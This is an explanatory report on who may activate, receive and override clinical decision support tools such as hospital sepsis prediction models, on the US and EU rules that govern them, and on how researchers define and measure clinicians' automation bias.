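# Access controls on clinical decision support and their effect on automation bias

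## What clinical decision support is and who controls it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts, risk scores, recommendations or reference information about a particular patient. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the system in which hospital staff write notes and place orders. It ranges from a pop-up about a penicillin allergy to a model that estimates which patients will deteriorate. Hospitals give employees different powers over these tools through access controls, which are rules in software or hospital policy about who may switch a tool on, receive its output, and act on or dismiss that output.

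Hospitals have bought or built many tools to watch for sepsis, for example, because this life-threatening reaction to infection responds best to early treatment and is hard to recognise in its first hours.

### One sepsis score, from the committee to the bedside

In December 2022, UC San Diego Health switched on a sepsis model called COMPOSER in its two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the preparation for launch. The ethics board and a hospital committee that coordinates quality improvement and research approved the project. About six months before launch, the hospital formed a team from several professions and surveyed nurses about what they needed. It then ran the model in "silent mode", in which the software scored real patients and physicians checked the scores, but the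 staff treating those patients could not see the alerts.

Someone then has to build the alert in the record system and turn it on. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed people involved in each stage of this work at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. There, specialty committees decide on requests for new alerts, senior clinicians help to design them, and an information systems team creates and maintains them. Responsibility varies among hospitals. In a national survey by ONC, the US federal office that certifies health record software, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 66% held a dedicated AI committee accountable for evaluating it, 56% a decision support committee and 41% their IT staff. Three-quarters of these hospitals named more than one group.

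Every hour in San Diego, COMPOSER uses each emergency patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for it appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the doctor immediately, which she can do by message from inside the alert. The hospital chose to alert nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 or 20 patients may not have the right chart open. Nurses said they would notify the doctor in about 55% of cases and closed the chart without answering in about 6%.

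The doctor therefore hears of the score through a colleague and decides whether to order antibiotics and fluids. After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, while Boussina and colleagues' statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert. However, the study had no comparison group from the same months, and the death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

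### Written rules, learned models and chatbots

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) uses a much simpler tool. Under CHOP's *Sepsis — Best Practice Alert*, an alert fires when a patient meets two of three criteria: fever or hypothermia, low blood pressure, or a sustained change in breathing rate. Anyone with the chart can check by hand whether it should have fired. This is evidence-based decision support, which applies written rules, usually from clinical guidelines, and does not learn from data. COMPOSER is predictive decision support, which uses a model that learned relationships from training data. The term "evidence-based" is slightly misleading because it describes where the logic came from, and a learned model may well have more studies behind it than a written rule.

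The Epic Sepsis Model, from the company whose record system many US hospitals use, is the predictive tool that matters most in practice. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first, which had done poorly in several independent tests. The second version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. The model combines them through a large collection of decision trees, a calculation that no nurse could redo at the bedside.

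ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a leaflet for clinicians, classifies large language models as predictive decision support, along with sepsis scores, forecasts of missed appointments and software that estimates kidney function. A chatbot that answers a doctor's question about a patient's dose or diagnosis is therefore predictive decision support, even though it responds only when asked.

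Who controls the chatbot depends on where it runs. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI inside their record systems in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Hospitals can attach permissions to these tools. A public chatbot on a doctor's own phone is outside the record system, so the hospital has little more than written policy to control its use. This gap in control is probably not small. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in which 81% used AI professionally, more than double the share three years earlier. That figure covers every professional use, so the share who put clinical questions to a chatbot may be much lower.

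### Three permissions

"Access" to a decision support tool can mean permission to activate it, to receive its output, or to use or override that output. People often confuse these, as the ONC leaflet does. It says clinicians can "select (or activate)" decision support, which a ward nurse could easily take to mean that she can choose which alerts she sees. The certification rule behind the leaflet is narrower. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), record software must let "a limited set of identified users" configure these tools. ONC explains that these are the people to whom an organisation has given the necessary privileges, which most clinicians will never have.

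Activation means switching a tool on in an organisation's record system. The group with the skills for this work can be fairly large, though it is still small compared with a hospital's clinical staff. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has more than 80 physicians trained and certified to develop and maintain decision support, according to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*.

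Who receives the output is a separate setting, and hospitals with similar sepsis models have set it very differently. UC San Diego sends its alert to emergency nurses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a tool at Duke whose output goes to a rapid response nurse. Ochsner Health, a hospital system based in Louisiana, built one alert for nurses, another for doctors, and a checklist that the whole care team can see (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023, *Alert to Action*).

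The Ochsner alerts also show what permission to use or override an alert involves. Under a nursing protocol, a nurse who answers yes to three screening questions may order a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis), increase monitoring and start a treatment timer. A doctor may start the full inpatient protocol, or opt out by choosing a reason from a list. If the doctor chooses the reason that the patient does not have sepsis, the alert is silenced for 24 hours. This apparently silences it for other clinicians too, since Fixler and colleagues describe only one reason, "chart review", as silencing the alert just for the clinician who chose it.

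Far fewer people may be able to activate a model than receive its alerts. The organisations that use Epic's second sepsis model have about eight hospitals each on average. Suppose one with eight hospitals lets only five analysts activate the model, and 400 nurses and doctors in each hospital receive its alerts. Those five people then decide what about 3,000 others will see. The figure of 400 is an assumption and will be too high for small hospitals, but Khan and Schnipper emailed about 444 clinicians who receive alerts on the medical services of a single large hospital, and that count excluded nurses. Cutting the number of analysts from five to two would not reduce the number of people who receive the alerts. UC San Diego kept its audience small through the setting for who receives the alert. Its 235 alerts a month, at 1.65 per nurse, imply about 142 nurses.

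Hospitals usually manage these permissions through role-based access, which assigns permissions to roles such as emergency nurse, pharmacist or analyst. When a nurse moves to another department, an administrator changes her role and her permissions change with it. Alert rules can add conditions about place and patient. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic alert that reaches only registered nurses on the patient's care team, and only when the patient is an inpatient whose blood transfusion record is incomplete.

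Even when an alert goes to the right role, the recipient may not be able to do anything useful. Another Mayo alert prompts staff to check the medications a patient took before admission, a job that pharmacists and physicians share. It fires when a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. Over six months it appeared about 303,000 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time. A physician at the Brigham similarly complained about alerts for missing antiseptic wipes, asking why a doctor should have to order something that a nurse could order.

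The people who hold the different permissions also judge the same alert by different standards. A member of the Brigham's information systems team thought an alert that users accept 20% of the time was really good, and a committee member described a balance tilted towards over-alerting. One of the clinicians who receive the sepsis alert said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." This evidence comes from 22 interviews at one hospital, and colleagues suggested most of the clinicians, so it can't establish how common either view is. But it makes it doubtful that the people who activate a tool will learn unprompted how it performs on the ward.

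### How the output reaches the screen

An interruptive alert is a pop-up that stops the user until she responds. A passive display, such as a coloured banner, a score in a column or a sidebar, appears on the screen without requiring a response. Other tools stay closed until someone opens them; the usual example is the infobutton, a small icon that links to reference material. A system can use all three to give the same advice. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes an ordering system in which a drug warning pops up when the physician submits an order, a notification area keeps a copy, and an infobutton links to further information.

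Pop-ups are a minority of the alerts the software generates, though they attract most of the complaints. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted 51 million alert events in Mayo's hospitals in the first half of 2023, and 92.7% of them were passive or never appeared on a screen. Hospitals can also vary the form of an alert by setting. A case study from HIMSS (2024), a health information technology society, describes Ochsner's sepsis alerts as non-interruptive in the emergency department and adds that remote nursing teams may watch a list of patients who need monitoring.

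Access to a model's output can mean very different things depending on how the output is displayed. One doctor with access may open a sepsis score if she wishes, while another must answer a pop-up before placing an order.

### How often the advice is wrong

Three measures describe a tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

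When a condition is rare, a tool can have respectable sensitivity and specificity but a poor positive predictive value. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's second model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. In 1,000 stays, then, about 33 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 20 of them. It also wrongly flags about 120 of the other 967. About 20 of the 140 alerts are therefore correct, which is a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one.

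Even this figure may overstate the model's performance, because it counts each patient once, by their highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician on shift would see, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

These figures depend partly on the alert threshold, which each health system sets for itself. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but also causes more false alarms. Wong and colleagues looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems. It ranged from 14 to 37 on the 100-point scale, and the positive predictive value at that threshold ranged from 13% to 26%. Whoever has permission to configure the model therefore partly determines how much wrong advice everyone else receives.

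A clinician who receives these alerts has to reject most of them and still act on the few that are right. She may make mistakes through automation bias (giving automated advice more weight than it deserves) or alert fatigue (paying less attention after many false or irrelevant alerts). Hospitals can restrict who activates a tool, who receives its output, and who may use or override it. This report examines which of these limits, if any, changes how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

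## Rules on who may activate decision support and who must check it

US hospitals largely decide for themselves who may activate a decision support tool, receive its output and override it. Since 2012, federal rules have required record software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision support. This requirement applies only to the software, so a hospital can use certified software without restricting who activates decision support. The law on checking a tool's output is separate. In the United States, it consists mainly of a test for which software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, it will include a duty to appoint competent people to oversee certain tools.

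### Where the wording came from

Developers seeking certification under ONC's programme submit their software to authorised bodies, which check that it has the capabilities required by a list of criteria. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so companies that sell to hospitals have little choice. By 2021, 96% of hospitals had a certified system, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule issued when ONC was called ASTP/ONC.

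The first criterion for decision support, from 2010, required software to apply rules by specialty or clinical priority, produce alerts in real time, and report how many alerts users responded to. ONC's *Health Information Technology* (2012) revised the criterion to require that software let a limited set of identified users activate decision support. Software also had to let a limited set of users, with "system administrator" as the example, configure the tools according to a user's role.

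An administrator activates a warning about kidney function to make it available in the hospital's system, and can configure it by role so that doctors and pharmacists receive it but physiotherapists do not. The 2012 wording therefore covered two of the three permissions, activating a tool and receiving its output, but not who may act on an alert or override it.

### Why ONC extended the clause to predictive tools

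The wording stayed in place for more than a decade. In January 2024, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, replaced the criterion with one that also covers predictive decision support. The old criterion expired at the start of 2025.

HTI-1 removed the system administrator example, which ONC called unnecessary, from the wording on identified users. This probably changed little in practice, although the example suggested a technician, and some hospitals, such as Vanderbilt, give the work to clinicians. In a larger change, HTI-1 required software to let identified users activate predictive tools as well as evidence-based ones.

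ONC gave several reasons for this, nearly all of them about software. Activating a tool takes the same technical capability whether the tool applies a written rule or a learned model. Developers could therefore extend what they had built, which would mean fewer updates, and the people who activate tools would have a consistent experience. ONC also wanted to clear up confusion caused by its proposal, in which the paragraph's heading mentioned only evidence-based decision support but the text covered electronic decision support in general.

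The extension was also meant to give hospitals more room to use predictive models. ONC had originally proposed that developers declare whether their software enabled or connected to predictive tools, and those who answered "no" would have been exempt from some requirements. It abandoned this idea because it came to think that hospitals with such software would have technical trouble using models they had built themselves or bought elsewhere. Uniform requirements meant that every hospital with certified software could activate and document predictive tools, whoever had made them.

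In explaining the clause, ONC did not give automation bias as a reason for it or argue that clinicians would follow wrong advice less often if fewer people could activate the tools. HTI-1 does discuss bias, but in these passages the word means that an algorithm works worse for some groups of patients or reinforces existing inequalities. ONC came closer when it warned that a hospital without up-to-date documentation might use a tool on the wrong patients or fail to notice its risks, but the remedy it proposed was better information.

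The clause sets no standard for the people who activate the tools, and it does not mention training, clinical experience or knowledge of statistics. Careful activators may still reject bad models, but this safeguard against automation bias would depend on the activators rather than on the clause.

### What the clause requires of a hospital

A hospital that gave all 400 of its nurses and doctors the privilege to activate decision support would not break the certification rule, which describes what software must be able to do. The developer's product would remain certified because it could still assign the privilege to a smaller group. The hospital's choice would be unwise, however, since any of the 400 could switch on an alert for everyone else.

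ONC supports this reading in its guidance to developers, where it writes that the capability "can be constrained" to users with the necessary privileges. Developers therefore do not have to build an activation screen for every user, but the word "limited" does not cap the number of users a hospital can authorise. When ONC applied the same phrase to the documentation of decision support tools, it wrote that "any number and configuration of users" could have access, according to the organisation's needs.

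Certification often requires software to have a feature without requiring anyone to use it. HTI-1 requires software to let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based decision support, but ONC noted that a customer still has to choose to switch the feedback function on. In the 2025 proposal, ASTP/ONC explained that hospitals in the Medicare programmes must "have" software with the certification programme's privacy and security features, which include access control, but that the Medicare programmes have not required hospitals to use them.

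The clause still helps hospitals that want to restrict activation, because any certified product should support the restriction without a paid modification. A separate criterion on authentication and access control requires software to support role-based access in general. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed removing that criterion and the 12 others on privacy and security. It argued that other federal rules already require hospitals to protect patient data, and that many hospitals prefer to buy security products that work across all their systems. The final rule kept all 13 criteria, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter.

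Hospitals may have other reasons to restrict activation that don't depend on the clause, including malpractice liability and the disruption a badly built alert can cause across a whole ward. A hospital that lets only five analysts activate its tools has therefore made a local decision, and federal certification only ensures that the software can carry it out.

### Feedback from the people who receive alerts

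The feedback requirement in HTI-1 matters for oversight because it connects the people who receive alerts with those who activate them. Any user must be able to comment on an evidence-based tool. A limited set of identified users must be able to export these comments with the user, date, location and action taken, such as accepting, ignoring, modifying or overriding the advice. An analyst could then see, for example, that the night staff of one unit override an alert almost every time, and ask them why.

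ONC proposed something similar in 2015 but dropped it because many commenters said that record systems could already do this. Research over the next seven years indicated that the function was not widely available. When ONC proposed it again, commenters objected that requiring a record of the "action taken" would reduce decision support to simple yes-or-no designs, and that a passive alert has no action to record. ONC kept the requirement but limited it to evidence-based tools, which some commenters had said it suited best.

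The certification rule's feedback requirement oddly leaves out predictive tools, so developers need not provide a way to collect feedback on them. A nurse who thinks an allergy rule is wrong can often explain the error, and an analyst can read the rule and correct it. Nobody can find the fault in a learned sepsis score that way, so reports from the bedside are among the few ways to learn that the model is failing on a particular kind of patient. Hospitals can still choose to collect this feedback, as UC San Diego does through the answers in its sepsis alert. The 2025 proposal did not change the feedback requirement.

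### Source attributes and who could read them

From January 2025, HTI-1's most ambitious provision required certified software that came with a predictive tool to make 31 source attributes available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these attributes as covering who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, the data used to train it, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Evidence-based tools had a shorter list, which included whether the tool used information such as a patient's race, language or age.

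ONC required developers of record software to fill in this information for any model they offered as part of their product, including another company's large language model. They had no such duty for a model that a hospital had built or bought separately, even if its output appeared in their software. Epic therefore had to complete the attributes for the sepsis model it supplies to its customers. For a hospital's own sepsis model running in Epic's software, Epic had to provide only the blank fields.

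Developers could also omit information on certain attributes, including the tool's validity in local data, as long as the software indicated that the information was not available. They could therefore comply with the rule without testing their models at the customer's hospital. The omission can still be informative, because a committee that finds no local results knows that it should do its own test before launch.

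HTI-1 did not guarantee that bedside clinicians could read this information. ONC had proposed that users be able to reach it on the screen itself, by clicking through, or by following a link. Some commenters worried about clutter and about restricting designers. ONC dropped the proposed wording from the final rule and required access only for a limited set of identified users. A hospital could put a link beside every sepsis score or reserve the information for the staff who handle purchasing and implementation, and ONC mentioned both arrangements as acceptable.

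The attributes therefore had an ambiguous purpose from the start. One commenter told ONC that most of the information would matter when an organisation chose and installed a tool, and much less during care. ONC replied that the information would be useful in both settings. A clinician might check whether a model worked well for patients like hers, and the organisation might use the same information when buying a tool and in later analysis.

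HTI-1 added a requirement for developers to analyse the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, take steps to reduce them, and have a system of governance. Developers also had to publish a summary of these risk management practices through a public link and keep it up to date.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, in late December, and a few provisions start on 1 January 2027. The proposed rule had scheduled the decision support changes to start with the main part.

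Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven. For decision support, this means developers no longer have to provide the 31 source attributes or apply risk management to the predictive tools they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic. Trade coverage often calls the attributes "model cards", a general term for a standard fact sheet about an AI model, as Pennic (2026) does in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

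The activation clause very probably survives in the amended regulation. The proposal kept the requirement that software "enable a limited set of identified users to select (i.e., activate)" both types of decision support, and changed only the text around it. It removed a reference to checks for drug interactions and allergies, which another criterion already covers. It also shortened the list of data that predictive tools must be able to use, because developers had complained about having to support items that hardly any model would need, such as the type of a patient's phone number. ONC then retreated from much of the proposal, cutting 14 criteria instead of the planned 34, so it is unlikely to have gone further than planned on this clause. This is an inference from the proposal, and only the wording of the amended regulation can confirm it.

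If the clause survives, certified software will still have to let selected people switch on a predictive model, but the developer will no longer have to tell those people how the model was trained or how well it performed.

### Did anyone read the source attributes?

ASTP/ONC defended the removal mainly by citing a lack of results. It had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute since the beginning of 2025. It also had found no public evidence that the requirement had led any hospital to test an algorithm on local data or remove a deficient one. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use such information while caring for patients. The agency concluded that its earlier assumption about the value of the attributes was incorrect.

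ONC also withdrew its 2024 estimate that hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive sepsis models, which would save up to $3 billion over ten years. By the end of 2025 it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI, and it said it understood that the expected benefits were not appearing.

The remaining arguments concerned fairness and policy. Developers of certified software had to meet these requirements while other companies selling similar AI did not, and ONC lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Developers said the burden discouraged innovation. President Trump had also revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety and told agencies to review the rules that followed from it. An agency under that instruction might well have removed the attributes even with better evidence that people used them.

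The missing evidence shows that the agency could not demonstrate a benefit, which a regulator should care about when it imposes costs. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone used the information. The attributes had been available for less than a year when the proposal came out, which is a short time for a hospital to change a purchasing decision, let alone for researchers to study the change and publish. Hospitals did not have to report who opened the attributes, and an administrator who reads a fact sheet and decides against a model leaves no public record unless she writes about it. The statement about busy clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to do the work. Those developers are in a good position to know how their software is used, but they also had an interest in the answer.

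The best reply to the agency is that the real readers were the committees that choose and approve tools, so it is a little unfair to count the absence of doctors and nurses as a failure of the rule. A nurse with a sepsis alert on her screen has a minute or two to decide about one patient, and a description of the training data will rarely help her. A committee has weeks to decide whether the model should run at all. Most hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had a committee to evaluate it, so many people had the job of reading such documents. ONC itself had said that a hospital could restrict the attributes to this kind of reader.

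Some evidence supports this reply. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, in a handbook on clinical AI, tells hospitals to require the source attributes before they accept a clinical AI tool, and to treat a vendor that cannot supply them as out of compliance with federal requirements. It reports that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards. But the handbook also states that a hospital must provide the 31 attributes for models it builds itself, whereas HTI-1 placed its duties on developers of certified software and only required that hospitals have somewhere to record the information. More importantly, requiring a document does not show that it changed any decision. The agency's complaint included administrators, and nobody seems to have answered it with an example of a committee that rejected a model because of its attributes.

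A useful study would compare the predictive tools that hospitals adopted, rejected or switched off before and after January 2025, and ask the committees what they had read. Without such a study, it is reasonable to think that the attributes helped some well-staffed hospitals but made little difference at the bedside.

Their removal will probably matter most to hospitals that cannot test a model themselves. A hospital that can run a model silently before launch, as UC San Diego did, can measure how often it is wrong among the hospital's own patients, which is more useful than any vendor's fact sheet. A small hospital may have only the fact sheet. It can still ask for the same facts in its contract, and some developers will keep supplying them, but it can no longer tell a reluctant vendor that federal certification requires them.

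### The US test for advice that a professional can check

Certification deals with software features. The main federal provision about the clinician who reads the output is in the part of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 that determines which software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and developers generally prefer to avoid its oversight because approval takes time and money.

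Under the Act, decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them for a decision about a patient.

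The last condition comes close to a legal definition of oversight, but it governs the software's design and intended use. It gives the clinician a chance to check each recommendation. If she accepts them all without looking at the reasons, she has not broken this law, and her habit does not make the software a device. Software can therefore meet the condition whether or not clinicians check its recommendations.

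It is also much easier to apply to written rules than to learned models. A nurse can check CHOP's sepsis rule against the chart by hand. With COMPOSER, she can only review the reasons listed in the alert. If one of them is an abnormal laboratory value, she can check whether the value is real or came from a spoiled sample, but not whether the model gave it the right weight. It is hard to say whether a list of reasons counts as the "basis" of a recommendation, and developers have an obvious interest in saying that it does.

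In its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA explained how it interpreted the four conditions. The September 2022 version named automation bias. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one specific answer than on software that gives a list of options, and that urgency makes this worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. Under this reasoning, software that raises a sepsis alarm was a device, because the patient's condition leaves little time for independent review.

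In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed the first point. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the rest of the test. There is a sensible case for this, because adding two inferior antibiotics to the one a guideline recommends does not make anyone safer. But the developer has to judge in advance that only one option is appropriate, and automation bias does harm when that judgement is wrong for a particular patient. The revision makes it easier to sell software with the kind of output that the FDA had earlier described as more likely to produce over-reliance. The guidance does not settle how much more likely, which is an empirical question.

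The two agencies' categories overlap only partly. ONC's definition of predictive decision support applies regardless of the level of risk or who developed the tool, while the FDA considers the tool's purpose and whether a professional can review its advice. A sepsis model may thus be predictive decision support for ONC and a device for the FDA, while a model that forecasts missed appointments falls under ONC's definition but is of little interest to the FDA.

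The FDA's 2022 guidance advised developers to help professionals review a recommendation by describing the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. Much of this was also in ONC's list of source attributes, which are now being removed. FDA guidance is not binding, but a developer that wants its product to stay outside device regulation still has a reason to disclose these facts. The reason is weaker for a company whose product is already a device or that expects nobody to enforce the test.

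### The European duty to appoint competent overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, more directly regulates the people who check the output. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Decision support is usually high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, as is normal in Europe for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also classifies systems for the triage of emergency patients as high-risk.

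Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The American activation clause contains nothing comparable.

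Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, however. A provider could try to meet this part of Article 14 with a warning in the manual and a short notice on the screen. Experiments can test whether clinicians who know about automation bias make fewer commission errors. The Act rests on the assumption that awareness is worth having, but does not specify how much error it should prevent.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a junior doctor may recognise that a recommendation is wrong and still follow it if she believes that only a consultant may override the system. A hospital that made her responsible for overseeing the tool but did not let her reject its advice would not comply. The hospital must also follow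 the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which includes most decision support that counts as a medical device. There is therefore no experience yet of how hospitals comply with Articles 14 and 26, or of how strictly national authorities will interpret the word "competence".

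The Act does not limit how many people may use a system. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for clinical advice, and Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise oversight with their own staff. One hospital might train every nurse and doctor who receives a sepsis alert. Another might find that too expensive and send the alerts to a few trained nurses, who would pass on the ones they believed. Both could satisfy Article 26, although only the second would restrict access to the output.

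## What automation bias is and how it is measured

The FDA and the AI Act both refer to automation bias, but testing whether a hospital's staff are prone to it requires a precise definition. A person shows automation bias only if she gives automated advice more weight than it deserves and, as a result, makes an error she would otherwise have avoided.

Suppose a junior doctor is admitting a patient who is allergic to penicillin. She is about to prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and paracetamol, which the patient needs. The prescribing software fails to flag the amoxicillin, but it flags the paracetamol as a duplicate because it still lists an earlier prescription that ended last month. If she prescribes the amoxicillin because no alert appeared, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If she leaves out the paracetamol because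 of the alert, she makes a commission error, which means acting on automated advice that is wrong. The patient's chart contains the information she needs to avoid both errors.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree for automation bias. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, and every list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The alerts were correct for three patients. For another three, the software missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one, and for the remaining three it gave no alerts.

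The students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of cases when the software failed to flag it, and in 49% of cases when they had no alerts. A student who would have prescribed the drug anyway made the error through ignorance or carelessness, not automation bias, even though her prescription looks the same. Only about 29 percentage points are therefore attributable to the faulty software. For commission errors, the students left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases after a false alert and in 7% without one, so nearly the whole effect came from the software.

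### From the cockpit to the laboratory

The idea comes from aviation. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with an engine on fire and an automated checklist that told them to shut down the other engine. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

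Later in the decade, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term in *Automation bias* as errors of omission and commission that result from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Their definition includes a cause, which is that the person relies on the tool instead of looking for herself. The definition at the start of this section doesn't specify a cause, which is safer because researchers still disagree about it.

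People might also have missed the same things without a computer. Skitka tested this on 80 students in laboratory work with Mosier, which she reported to NASA in *Automation*. The students flew eight short simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but the map and gauges were always right, so anyone who looked at them would know what to do.

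Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. People can evidently rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its reliability, since these students estimated that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

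Other researchers had been studying complacency, in which a person who supervises an automated system stops monitoring it closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both bodies of work and explained them with a single model based on attention. In this model, people with several competing tasks shift their attention away from the automated one. Because the machine is usually right, nothing bad happens, and they check even less the next time. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe complacency in health care as partly "learned carelessness". If this is correct, a very reliable tool may leave its users less prepared for a failure than a mediocre one would.

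One of Skitka's results fits the attention account poorly. If the aid had freed attention from the gauges, students using it should have followed the target better with the joystick. Their tracking did not improve significantly, and they found the experiment as difficult as students without the aid did.

### Complacency and anchoring

Complacency is a failure to monitor, and it does not always lead to an error. A nurse who never looks at the chart behind a sepsis score is complacent on every shift, including the many shifts when the score is right. She shows automation bias only when a wrong score leads her to make a mistake she would have avoided without it. A nurse can also be biased without being complacent if she reads the whole chart and still believes a wrong score. The two are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, because not looking usually causes them.

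Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is measured by how far she moves from her first estimate toward the advice. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40%, and her final answer is 30%, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this measure with 28 pathology staff, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view.

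Moving halfway brought her closer to the true figure if it is 35%. If it is 20%, she moved away from a correct answer and put the sample on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Rosbach and colleagues count a change as automation bias only when wrong advice moves a correct first judgement across the 25% line. Anchoring occurs with good advice as well as bad, and moving halfway towards the estimate of a competent, independent adviser is often sensible.

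### When the tool is usually better than the doctor

Justified trust is hard to distinguish from automation bias. A junior doctor might be right in 80% of cases of a certain kind, and a tool in 90%. If she disagrees with the tool about one patient but follows it, and it is wrong, that error alone doesn't show whether she was biased, because following the more accurate tool may have been reasonable.

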